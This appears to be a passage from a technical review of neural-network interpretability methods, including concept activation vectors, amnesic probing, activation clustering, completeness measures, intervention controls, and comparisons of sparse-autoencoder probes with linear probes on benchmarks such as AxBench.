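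For example, suppose two classes have centroids at (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both centroids point mostly along the first axis, but only the second axis distinguishes the classes, so pushing an activation further along the first axis would not affect the choice between them.

### Sensitivity to a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known test of sensitivity, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the researcher trains a linear probe to distinguish striped images from random ones and takes the probe's direction *v*, scaled to length 1. For each photograph of a zebra, TCAV then computes how fast the zebra score would change if the activation *h* moved slightly along *v*:

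S = lim(ε→0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h) · v

Here *g* is the part of the network from that layer to the zebra score, and ∇g(h) is its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. S is a directional derivative, and the TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Training a probe on any two sets of images, even random ones, will produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe about 500 times, with a different batch of random images as negative examples each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" seemed important for predicting zebras, but it failed this test.

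A direction could pass this test by scoring consistently across the 500 runs, without representing the concept. If the rest of the network is linear, for example, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so even a random direction will score either 0 or 1 unless it is exactly perpendicular to the gradient. A stricter test would use random images as the positive examples too, to show how extreme the scores of meaningless concepts can be. Repeated runs also cannot correct a biased set of positive examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted striped images by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits.

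"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on a case where the right answer was roughly known. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and the captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed how far it had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers the balance depended on how reliable the captions were. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who looked at heat maps of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

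TCAV also helped explain a medical classifier's errors. A network that grades diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the network's output for mild cases was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. A doctor consulted by Kim and colleagues wanted the model to give that sign less weight.

A derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change in the current activation. If an image of a zebra has so many stripes that the network's zebra score has levelled off, S could be zero even though removing all the stripes would change the prediction. A network can also be very sensitive to a direction along which its activations rarely vary, and such a direction explains few of its predictions.

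Combinations of concepts cause another problem, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate with the logical function XOR. With two concepts, XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is present, which one can write as

g = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The derivative along the first concept is 1 − 2x₂, so it is +1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present. If half the examples of the class have only the first concept and half have only the second, the TCAV score for each concept is 0.5. In the t-test, 0.5 is the expected score for an irrelevant concept, yet the output depends entirely on these two concepts.

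### Removing a concept

A more direct test is to remove a concept from the activations and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, the language model from the clustering experiments. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the directions that the probe relied on. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the deletion is

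h′ = h − (w · h) w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe was more than one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

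BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
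| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting that information did not reduce the model's prediction accuracy. Deleting the 12 broad parts of speech lowered it by 32 points, and random deletion explains only about four of those. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model's predictions was close to zero (0.085). Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model may not use a concept at the point in the network where a probe can decode it.

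Deleting grammatical relations (first row) lowered the score by 87 points, only five more than deleting random directions. Both deletions did a lot of damage because BERT's activations have only 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the five-point difference is much weaker support for this than the full drop suggests.

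In another control, they gave the word-prediction layer the correct label of the deleted property for each word and retrained it. If the deletion had removed only that property, this should restore the lost accuracy. Accuracy returned to between 92.7% and 97.3% for five of the properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other information. Retraining alone adds three or four points, so these figures slightly overstate the recovery.

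Even the result for phrase boundaries holds only when BERT can see the word it has to predict, and so mostly has to reproduce it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Deleting phrase starts lowered it to 56.9% and deleting phrase ends to 56.2%, while random deletion left it at 57.5% and 57.3%. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter a little when BERT has to work out a missing word. They may also matter more in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, since an edit near the output cannot undo earlier computation. The procedure also deletes only what a linear probe can find, so later computation might still recover the property nonlinearly.

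### Scoring groups that nobody named

TCAV and amnesic probing both need labelled examples. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by combining TCAV with clustering. Its method, ACE, takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to full image size, runs it through the network and clusters the resulting activations with k-means. After discarding segments far from their cluster's centre, it uses each cluster as a set of concept examples for TCAV.

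Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of the image classifier Inception-V3. The clusters were easy to recognise. Shown six segments at a time, thirty people picked the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled. The importance scores were sometimes surprising. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored as more important than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training photographs the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

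They then tested the scores by changing the pictures. On 1,000 photographs from the validation set, removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. In another test, they pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For over half of the classes, the network assigned more than 40% of these collages to the intended class, and for 20 classes it assigned more than 80%, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

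These interventions show that the segments are often enough to produce the prediction without the object's normal structure. But they change the picture, so they do not locate the feature in the activations. Boubekki and Clemmensen object that the segmentation ignores what the network represents, so ACE explains parts of images rather than internal features. They also object that an isolated crop is probably unlike anything in the network's training data. TCAV's derivative might have a different sign for an enlarged piece of jersey than for a jersey in a game, although ACE reduces this risk by computing the derivatives on whole photographs and using the crops only to find the direction.

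### Clustering explanations instead of activations

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) clusters heat maps that estimate how much each pixel contributed to an answer. The method for making a heat map starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it. The pixels' shares add up to the score. Two pictures that look different can fall into the same cluster because similar places in them contributed to the answer.

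One image classifier had high test accuracy on horses, but many of its heat maps were brightest in the lower left corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had a small copyright tag there, and other photographs rarely did. The classifier was an older, non-neural model that summarises an image with statistics called Fisher vectors. Heat maps for a neural network trained on the same pictures highlighted mainly the horse and rider.

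The researchers had noticed the tag by looking at individual heat maps. Their clustering method, SpRAy, then found it automatically. SpRAy shrinks the heat maps to a common size, groups them by similarity, and uses gaps in the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix to identify well-separated groups. For horses it found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones.

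SpRAy also found that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the borders of the picture. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the network's heat maps by hand. They had padded photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding usually continued a plain blue sky.

The clusters pointed to features that might drive the models' predictions, and changing those features confirmed that they did. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's aeroplane scores.

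### Paths through clusters

An activation cluster describes one layer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, run k-means separately at several layers and describe each input by the sequence of clusters it falls into, such as 0→1→1→1. They suggest that inputs with the same path go through the same intermediate concepts, but they describe their evidence as correlational.

Their first experiment planted a shortcut. They trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs, using pictures in which 90% of the cats had a red patch and 90% of the dogs a blue one. They then clustered 10,000 activations at each of four layers, with two clusters in the first three and three in the last. Almost every picture took one of three paths:

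| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 5 other or unlisted |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | mixed colours |

The first two paths follow the colour of the patch even more closely than they follow the animal, which is a good clue that the network represents colour. As with the grass, though, a path could follow the colour without the network using it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler showed that the network does use colour by giving the patches random colours, which lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 54%, close to guessing.

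Kroeger and Bindschaedler's second experiment used a network that classifies hair in photographs of celebrities as bald, black, blond, brown or grey. To measure how much of the network's behaviour the paths preserve, they trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict the network's answer from the path alone. With five clusters in the final layer, the forest agreed with the network 71% of the time using only that layer and 81% using the whole path. With 15 final clusters, agreement rose to about 90%. They call this agreement faithfulness. But because the random forest is a separate model, the agreement shows only that the paths contain enough information to predict most answers, not that the network reaches its answers through the regions.

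A robustness test suggests that many region boundaries have little effect on the network's predictions. After small shifts and changes of scale, inputs kept only 78% of their region assignments, while the network's predictions remained 92% accurate. Many activations must have crossed into another region without changing the answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the internal representation is drifting, which could be useful, but the same result would be expected if some of the boundaries had no effect on its predictions.

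The method scales to larger networks. In a vision transformer with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters at four layers, only 28,712 of the 800,000 possible paths occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. Rare paths can also reveal unfamiliar inputs. A variant that clusters six summary statistics of each activation detected pictures from other sources with an average AUROC of 0.97 on each of three datasets, where the best of three rival detectors scored 0.94, 0.96 and 0.79. The researchers tuned the number of clusters on images from a collection that also supplied one of the seven test sets, which may have raised the variant's scores slightly. Such a detector can work well even if its paths play no part in the model's predictions.

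### Whether a set of concepts is enough

Ten concepts could each have a high TCAV score and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh and colleagues therefore score whole sets of concepts. They project each activation onto the concept directions, set small values to zero, and train a small network to turn these concept scores back into an activation. The rest of the original network then makes its prediction from the rebuilt activation. The completeness of the set is

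η = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A set of concepts has a completeness of 1 if it preserves all of the network's accuracy, and 0 if it does no better than guessing. For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Two of the concepts covered negative phrases and two covered mostly positive ones.

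Completeness can detect combinations that TCAV misses. In the XOR example, each concept alone has a completeness of 0, but the two together have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, which average how much a concept adds to the score over every possible order of adding the concepts. In XOR, the first concept adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each concept comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

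A concept's Shapley value, which is its share of the credit for completeness, need not match how much changing the concept affects the prediction. Yeh and colleagues added short passages typical of each concept to the end of film reviews, whose average score had been 0.516 (higher is more positive). Passages for the first negative concept, such as "wasting my time", lowered the average to 0.103, while passages for the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept had the larger Shapley value (0.306 against 0.280). Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with mildly negative reviews that the first concept misses. Because the passages contain openly negative language, the experiment shows that the classifier responds to such language, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier uses these four particular directions.

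Completeness also measures what another trained component can recover, a limitation it shares with probing. For example, in work on k-means explanations of image networks, Boubekki and Clemmensen replaced ResNet34's final linear step with k-means, giving each class several centroids and choosing the class of the nearest one. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.1% to 85.6% on photographs of ten kinds of object and from 79.1% to 78.6% on 200 species of bird. In another version, they assigned each position in the picture to a centroid and chose the class with the most positions. This scored 85.5% on the objects and 75.2% on the birds. When they included activations from two earlier blocks of layers, which gave more detailed maps of the picture, accuracy fell to 77.9% and 52.8%.

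The new classifier uses centroids by construction, but the original network does not compute distances to them, and similar accuracy does not show that it relies on the same properties. Testing this would require changing an activation in a way that affects the two classifiers differently and measuring how the original's output changes.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that good reconstruction guarantees completeness under one condition. They compare the network's outputs with the outputs that one can recover from the concepts, so correct labels play no part. Their result is

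completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error is the resulting difference in the network's output, and the completeness error is the smallest such difference that any function of the concepts could achieve. The condition is that the rest of the network magnifies the difference between any two activations by at most a factor of L.

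By the inequality, if the rebuilt activation is close to the original and the remaining layers cannot magnify the gap much, the output must be close too. Kůr and colleagues tested this bound on ResNet-50 with k-means, a sparse autoencoder and three other methods. For all five methods, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final step and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had fairly little effect on the output. Reconstruction error can therefore make a dictionary look worse at explaining predictions than it is.

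The guarantee concerns information, so it holds even for dictionaries that nobody could understand. A dictionary with one entry for each number in the activation rebuilds the activation perfectly, as does a randomly rotated version of that dictionary, so both have zero completeness error. Kůr and colleagues say that what the concepts mean needs a separate evaluation.

They also examine how to divide a single prediction among concepts. A concept's contribution can be measured by adding it to an empty baseline, removing it from the full set, or multiplying its strength by the output's sensitivity to it. These three rules agree if the decoder and the rest of the network are both linear apart from constants. Otherwise they can contradict each other. In the XOR example with both concepts present, the output is 0. Adding either concept to an empty input raises the output from 0 to 1, so the first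 rule gives each concept a contribution of +1. Removing either one from the pair also raises the output from 0 to 1, so the second rule gives each −1. Both values correctly describe a particular change, so neither is the single correct measure of the concept's contribution.

### How interventions mislead

An intervention shows what the network does after the edit. To draw conclusions about how it normally works, a researcher also has to know that the network could have produced the edited activation.

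Replacing an activation with a centroid can break this condition, because a centroid may have an unusual length or lie in the empty middle of a ring. With the idealised circle of weekdays, suppose a later layer computes

max(0, 1 − |x| − |y|)

This is 0 at every point on the circle, so no day activates it, but it is 1 at the centroid, (0, 0). Any change in the output might therefore come from this new signal instead of from the loss of information about the day. The experiment that swapped in centroid directions on Qwen2.5-7B kept each activation's original length, so a change in length can't explain its results, but the new signal still could.

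Deleting a direction can also move activations far from their normal values. If the activations vary between 9 and 11 along some direction, setting that coordinate to 0 removes the variation but shifts every activation by about 10 units. Setting it to the average, 10, removes the same information and shifts each activation by at most 1 unit. Amnesic probing sets the deleted coordinates to 0, so some of the damage it measures could come from the shift rather than the lost information.

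An edit can also change the output through a pathway that is inactive on real text. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, *a*, *b* and *c*. The output is *c* + 2*b*, and the model continues in French when it is positive. On real text, *a* and *c* both track the concept "French", while *b* is always 0. Since *a* doesn't affect the output, the network normally relies on *c*.

A researcher suspects the diagonal direction between *a* and *b*. The test is to take an English text and replace its projection onto that diagonal with the projection from a French text:

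| Activation | *a* | *b* | *c* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| French text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| English, diagonal replaced | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| English, only *a* replaced | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| English, only *b* replaced | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The diagonal is decodable, because the projection onto it differs between the two languages, and replacing that projection makes the model continue in French. The diagonal therefore passes both tests, even though the network does not use it on real text. The edit moved some of the information in *a* into *b*, where it had never been before. Researchers can detect this problem by replacing *a* and *b* separately, or by noticing that *b* = 1 never occurs naturally. A method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect could find a diagonal like this one, because that goal does not exclude directions the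 network doesn't normally use.

A model may use a feature even if removing it doesn't change the model's predictions. Suppose a network classifies an animal as a zebra if it detects either stripes or a zebra-shaped head. For an ordinary zebra, which has both, removing either feature alone won't change the classification. Removing both will, which shows that the network needs at least one of them. Editing the wrong layer can also hide an effect, because the layer where groups of examples separate best may not be the one where editing changes predictions most.

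### Controls

Deleting random directions shows how much damage an edit as large as deleting the concept's direction would do anyway. But deleting the same number of directions doesn't guarantee edits of the same size, because a direction found by a probe often carries more variation than a random one. If activations vary five times as much along the concept's direction, deleting it moves them about five times as far. A better control scales the random edits to the same length. It also helps to use many random edits. If deleting the concept's direction has a greater effect than all of 99 random edits, a result that extreme would happen by chance only one time in 100.

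This control would not reveal the idle pathway. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction has almost no component along *b*, so the diagonal would still stand out from the random directions.

Copying the whole activation from another input ensures that the replacement is a vector the network can produce. The other input should preferably differ only in the concept, because the copy also transfers everything else in the activation. Copying only part of an activation can create an unnatural mixture, as it did in the French example, even though the replacement came from a real text. A researcher can check for this by comparing the edited activation's distance from its nearest real neighbours with the usual distance between neighbours. Even a complete copy may be inconsistent with the activations at other tokens, which still come from the original input.

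Measuring a direction's effect on held-out inputs guards against mistaking luck for a real effect. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 directions that do nothing, and the measured effect of each one varies randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured effect will typically be about 3.2, which would look impressive if that direction were the only one tested. On new inputs, its expected effect is 0. The researcher should therefore choose the direction, layer and strength of the edit on one set of inputs and measure the effect on another. If the researcher also writes down beforehand which outputs should change and which should stay the same, the second measurement tests the feature's supposed role as well as the size of its effect.

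## How the two approaches compare on concepts known in advance

To detect a known concept, such as "references to debugging", in a model's activations, a researcher can label some texts and train a probe, or search an existing dictionary that was built without labels. The search needs labels too, because the dictionary contains thousands of unnamed directions or regions. The researcher has to find the one that matches "debugging" before measuring how well it detects debugging.

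### Building a detector and selecting one

Labels determine much more in a probe than in a search. A linear probe on Gemma-2-2B uses them to set 2,304 weights, whereas a search uses them only to pick one of 16,384 entries whose directions are already fixed, which takes 14 bits of information. The researcher could also skip the labelled texts and choose an entry by its description, but the detector then depends on that description being accurate.

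Selecting a dictionary entry is therefore less prone to overfitting, but it can still overfit when the dictionary is large. With 72 positive and 72 negative texts, the AUROC of a meaningless entry varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 16,384 independent meaningless entries would score about 0.69 on those texts but about 0.5 on new ones.

If a dictionary contains a direction close to the concept, finding it should require fewer labels, and tolerate more errors in them, than fitting a direction from scratch. Dictionaries should therefore do best when labels are scarce or partly wrong.

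### A test on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested that expectation on 113 binary classification tasks, including whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence logically follows from another. The main experiments used the layer 20 activation of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

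Their SAE probes used labels twice, first to pick the 16 or 128 SAE directions whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, and then to train a logistic regression on those strengths alone. The competing methods were ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the full activation.

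When many methods are compared on many tasks, an SAE probe will do best on some of them by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each task, then measured that method's performance on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples per task, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks when available, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

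The researchers also tested harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Having SAE probes available did not meaningfully raise average performance at any setting, although the practitioner chose them on up to 40 tasks. To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. They compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, since corrupted validation data cannot be used to choose reliably between methods. The SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

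SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression on new kinds of data. One SAE direction detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the direction did not activate on the French phrase. A reader could not have predicted this failure from a description such as "mentions of living rooms".

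One result matched the prediction from the argument about labels. A single SAE direction seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and its output often differed from the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. Logistic regression trained on the faulty labels also flagged many of these sentences, but the single direction was considerably more accurate on them, plausibly because it was fixed in advance and could not learn the errors in the labels. On all the sentences, however, the two methods were about equally accurate.

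### How to combine the tokens

An earlier study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why they had found none. The earlier study had used the highest strength each SAE direction reached on any token of a text. When they did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token. They then let the ordinary probes use the whole text through a learned weighting of its tokens. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, which means that more than half of their apparent advantage had come from using more tokens than the baselines.

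The choice of how to combine tokens can affect results more than switching between most detectors does. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) detected concepts in photographs with linear classifiers on a Llama model that handles images. On one dataset, the F1 score was 0.36 using the last token, 0.67 using the average over tokens and 0.83 using only the tokens with extremely high scores. A comparison between a probe and a dictionary therefore means little unless both combine tokens in an equally suitable way.

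### Why the sparse code did not help

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) think dictionaries are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. They explain in *Position* that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information about a token than the original activation, so a classifier that uses it has less to work with. This is true, but it does not prove that the classifier will do worse. A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can use information, as Alain and Bengio's lion example showed, and the SAE's nonlinear encoder could in principle have made some concepts easier to read.

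Reconstruction error is also a poor predictor of what an SAE discards. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two equally sparse reconstructions can have the same error while one preserves a concept that the other damages. Adding a training loss term that protects linear predictions reduced the damage by about 11% on GPT-2 without worsening reconstruction. But in a test on a Pythia model, the added term did not improve probes limited to a few SAE directions.

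Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar when they compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better in probing, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the team suggested that reconstruction loss may not be a good measure of usefulness. They described their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

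The study acknowledges that even a dictionary of the network's true features might help a probe only a little, so a dictionary's failure to help does not show that its features are false. It also acknowledges that more work on the SAE probes might have made them competitive, though more work might have improved the baselines too.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment", citing its own results and parallel work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did better and took little compute. The decision does not independently confirm the 113-task study, because two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on that study. Beating an SAE also does not make a probe reliable on new data. Wang and colleagues,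 for example, found probes that missed most harmful prompts.

### AxBench

Rumbelow's comparison of averages and exemplars used a benchmark from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's 500 concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts by answering ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. The model under study wrote most of the negative texts by answering other instructions normally. The test set also includes harder negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in an unrelated sense. For a concept about river banks, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

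The table gives the average AUROC over the 500 concepts at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The figure for Exemplar Partitioning is Rumbelow's, and the others are from Wu and colleagues:

| Detector | What the labelled texts are for | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Building | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | Building | 0.946 |
| Difference in means | Building | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 5,796 regions | Selecting | 0.937 |
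| Bag of words | Building | 0.931 |
| Prompting a language model | Nothing | 0.921 |
| SAE, best of 16,384 directions | Selecting | 0.911 |
| SAE, direction that supplied the concept | Nothing | 0.755 |

The largest gap is between the two SAE rows, which use the same dictionary. The last row scores lower, even though each concept is the description of the direction used to detect it. Using each concept's 144 training texts to choose a direction instead raised the score by 0.156. The dictionary usually contained a fairly good detector for the concept, but the description was attached to another entry. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results, because the automatic descriptions often concern single tokens and miss more abstract properties.

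The smaller gaps between methods are less certain. Wu and colleagues ran the same test on three other layers, one in the same model and two in Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over all four layers, difference in means scored 0.942, the linear probe 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938, and they found no significant difference among the three. An SAE with label-based selection scored 0.917, slightly above bag of words at 0.914.

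Exemplar Partitioning's lead over the SAE is also hard to attribute to its use of regions. The method was scored ten times, at five dictionary sizes with averages and with exemplars. Its 0.937 is the highest of those scores, and five of the ten were above the SAE's 0.911. Rumbelow also built the regions from the instruction-tuned model's activations, while the SAE was trained on the base model's, because Wu and colleagues had no SAE for the tuned model. Still, the regions took about a thousandth as much text to build as the SAE, and one chosen region came within 0.009 of a direction fitted to the labels.

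### What a count of words can do

The bag-of-words detector is a logistic regression trained on the word counts of each text, without any network activations. It scored 0.931, higher than the best SAE direction and nearly as high as a probe, so a high score on AxBench does not show that a detector has found anything the network computed from the words.

Wu and colleagues say that the method exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. Their procedure provides at least two possible ones. Most positive and negative texts come from different models, which may prefer different words. The instructions differ too. For a concept to do with code, every positive text answers an instruction about code, but only 15% of the ordinary negatives do. A detector that recognised nothing except code in general would rank a positive text above an ordinary negative 85% of the time and be left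 guessing in the other 15%. Its AUROC on those texts would be

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925

The harder negatives are valuable because they would lower this, but only the test set contains them, so training does not penalize a detector for using the shortcut. A more demanding benchmark would match the positive and negative texts for author and subject, and include concepts that cannot be identified from individual words, such as sarcasm or false statements.

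### Detecting a concept and producing it

AxBench also tests steering. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. AxBench combines the three ratings so that a failure on any one pulls the score down. Over the four layers, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. LoRA, which fine-tunes the model through a small set of added weights, scored 0.615, difference in means 0.239 and SAE directions 0.165.

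Detection scores predicted steering scores poorly. The linear probe had one of the best detection scores, but its direction scored only 0.098 at steering, below the SAE's. SAE directions selected for how well they detected the concept scored 0.157, slightly below the directions the concepts had come from.

SAEs may steer much better when their features are selected differently. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to choose and label SAE features and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen present this as a partial rebuttal of Wu and colleagues. The result shows that some of the SAEs' poor record at steering came from using the wrong features, but the improvement required supervision.

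### What region codes lose

A single region can detect a concept almost as well as a fitted direction, but replacing every activation by the name of its region discards a great deal. Rumbelow's probes on the share of a text's tokens in each region show how much. The table compares them, at four levels of detail, with the full probe, which used the activations themselves and was 95.9% accurate:

| Regions | Accuracy relative to the full probe |
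|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

Identifying one of 203 regions takes fewer than 8 bits per token, and identifying one of 20,295 takes about 14, whereas the full activation has 2,304 numbers. It is surprising that 14 bits are enough to keep 90.5% of the full probe's accuracy, but percentages of this kind make the region codes look better than they are, because they include accuracy that guessing would achieve. The tasks are two-way, and if guessing scored 50%, the full probe would be 45.9 points better than guessing. The probe on 203 regions would keep 62% of that improvement, and the probe on 20,295 would keep about 80%.

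The example of colour words from the section on naming shows why finer regions help. With ten regions, one for each colour, the shares don't show whether a text is French or English. With twenty, one for each colour in each language, no single region corresponds to "French", but a probe can add up the shares of the ten French regions. It can therefore recover a property that has no region of its own, provided the regions are fine enough to separate that property and labels are available to learn which regions to add. Rumbelow cautions that these results concern the benchmark's labels and do not measure how much of an activation's information is preserved.

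### Concepts spread over many directions

A concept can also be easy to decode without belonging to any single dictionary entry. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies a network that estimates the direction a neutrino came from, based on flashes of light recorded by the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice. Physicists can measure many relevant properties of each event, and the true direction was known because the events were simulated.

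The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 directions on the network's final 256-number activation. They counted a direction as validated only if it detected a property on held-out events and still did so among events matched on five other variables, such as total brightness and number of light pulses. One validated direction was active on bright events with little noise. Its AUROC was 0.91, or 0.79 after matching. All four SAEs trained with different seeds had a counterpart to this direction, and the counterpart met the full standard in three of them.

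A linear probe predicted the error in the network's estimate with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE direction passed validation for it. The probe had a large advantage because it could combine all 256 numbers, and its AUROC was measured without the matching applied to the SAE directions. The SAE reconstructed the activations well, explaining 99.4% of their variance, so the information about errors was probably spread over many directions. Depth in the detector was missing for a different reason. No direction for it passed at the final layer, but an SAE at layer 2 had one with an AUROC of 0.986.

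Neither decoding nor validation showed which features the network used. Removing the bright-event direction changed the average error in the estimate by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated directions, whereas replacing the whole activation with its average moved the estimate by 56 degrees. The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error, and this output did depend on the bright-event direction. Two outputs computed from the same layer can therefore differ in whether they use a feature.

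### Concepts that occur together

Most benchmarks score one concept at a time, so they do not measure whether a detector for one concept also responds to another. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, which let them control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely the probe's output or the best-matching SAE feature tracked each concept.

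Probes did better than SAEs up to a correlation of 0.9 between the two concepts, usually by a wide margin. The probes' performance held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. For comparison, in the section on probing, the nuisance that tilted the probe matched the concept in 90% of examples, which is a correlation of 0.8. One type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, was equally accurate at every level of correlation but started from a lower score. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods for anyone who already knows which concepts to look for.

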